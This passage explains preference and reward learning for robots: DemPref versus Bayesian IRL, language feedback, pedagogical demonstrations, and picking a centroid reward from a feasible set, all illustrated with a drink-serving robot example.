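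Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Each person used Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. People judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use. With Bayesian IRL, the robot sometimes made no attempt to reach the target, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. But people didn't find DemPref easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so people waited around 11 minutes for all 15.

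### Saying what matters

Language can resolve some ambiguities with less effort than any demonstration. The robot spilled drinks only while crossing a rug, so it couldn't tell from the rankings whether the spills or the rug mattered, and it gave each a weight of −0.4. If the owner says that the rug doesn't matter, the weight for the rug becomes 0 and the weight for spills becomes −0.8. To get the same information from a ranking, someone would have to record a spill on the bare floor.

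The robot must connect the owner's words to the right features, though, and a remark like "be careful with the drinks" could refer to spills, speed or the choice of route. *Show or Tell?* reports a teaching game in which teachers and learners didn't always perceive the same things. This mismatch hurt teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. A robot that has no feature for spills may therefore learn little from an instruction about them, even if it parses the sentence correctly.

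### Demonstrating in order to teach

People behave differently when they know that someone is trying to learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a teacher who considers what an observer would infer from each possible run. The observer starts with the usual posterior over reward functions, and the teacher then chooses run τ with probability

P(show τ | R) ∝ P(R | τ)^α

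where a higher α means a more deliberate teacher.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to distinguish their true weights, 0.6 and −0.8, from the weights that penalise cups and spills equally. With β = 1 and even odds beforehand, the robot gives the true weights a probability of 47% after seeing run B and 75% after seeing run A. An owner who is just serving drinks would most often choose B. An owner who is teaching with α = 1 would choose A 54% of the time, because the third cup shows that deliveries are welcome. The best demonstration depends on which misunderstanding the teacher expects, since A also has a spill and would be a bad lesson for a robot that was unsure whether spills matter.

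Ho and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 60 people each. In one, people moved through a grid of coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them points. People just doing the task took an efficient route to the goal. Those showing it to someone else visited more kinds of safe tile and retraced their steps more often, averaging 1.38 repeat visits compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm that did not account for teaching learned the true rewards better from the demonstrations meant to teach.

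The researchers partly protected that algorithm from misinterpreting the lessons by allowing only the goal tile to have a positive reward. Without this restriction, it might have inferred that people who walked in circles on safe tiles enjoyed being there. A learner designed to treat a demonstration as a lesson can use the detours as information, but its inferences then depend on the person having meant to teach.

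### Picking a central reward

When no more evidence is available, a method can still pick a sensible reward from the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use a direct formula to compute the set's centroid, or average point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes this as a way to make the chosen reward generalise better, and uses a related idea to favour rewards away from the edge of the set.

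A centre of the feasible set is a reasonable compromise, much as the mean reward is a good choice in Bayesian IRL. But its position depends on how one measures the set, a choice that acts as a prior, and computing it gives the robot no new information about the owner. When the robot knows only that B is the best of the three runs, the feasible directions run from 206.6° to 315°. The middle of that range gives weights of −0.16 for a cup and −0.99 for a spill, so the robot stays in the kitchen. Once the owner also ranks A above C, the range starts at 243.4°, and the same rule gives weights of 0.16 and −0.99, so the robot goes out with two cups.
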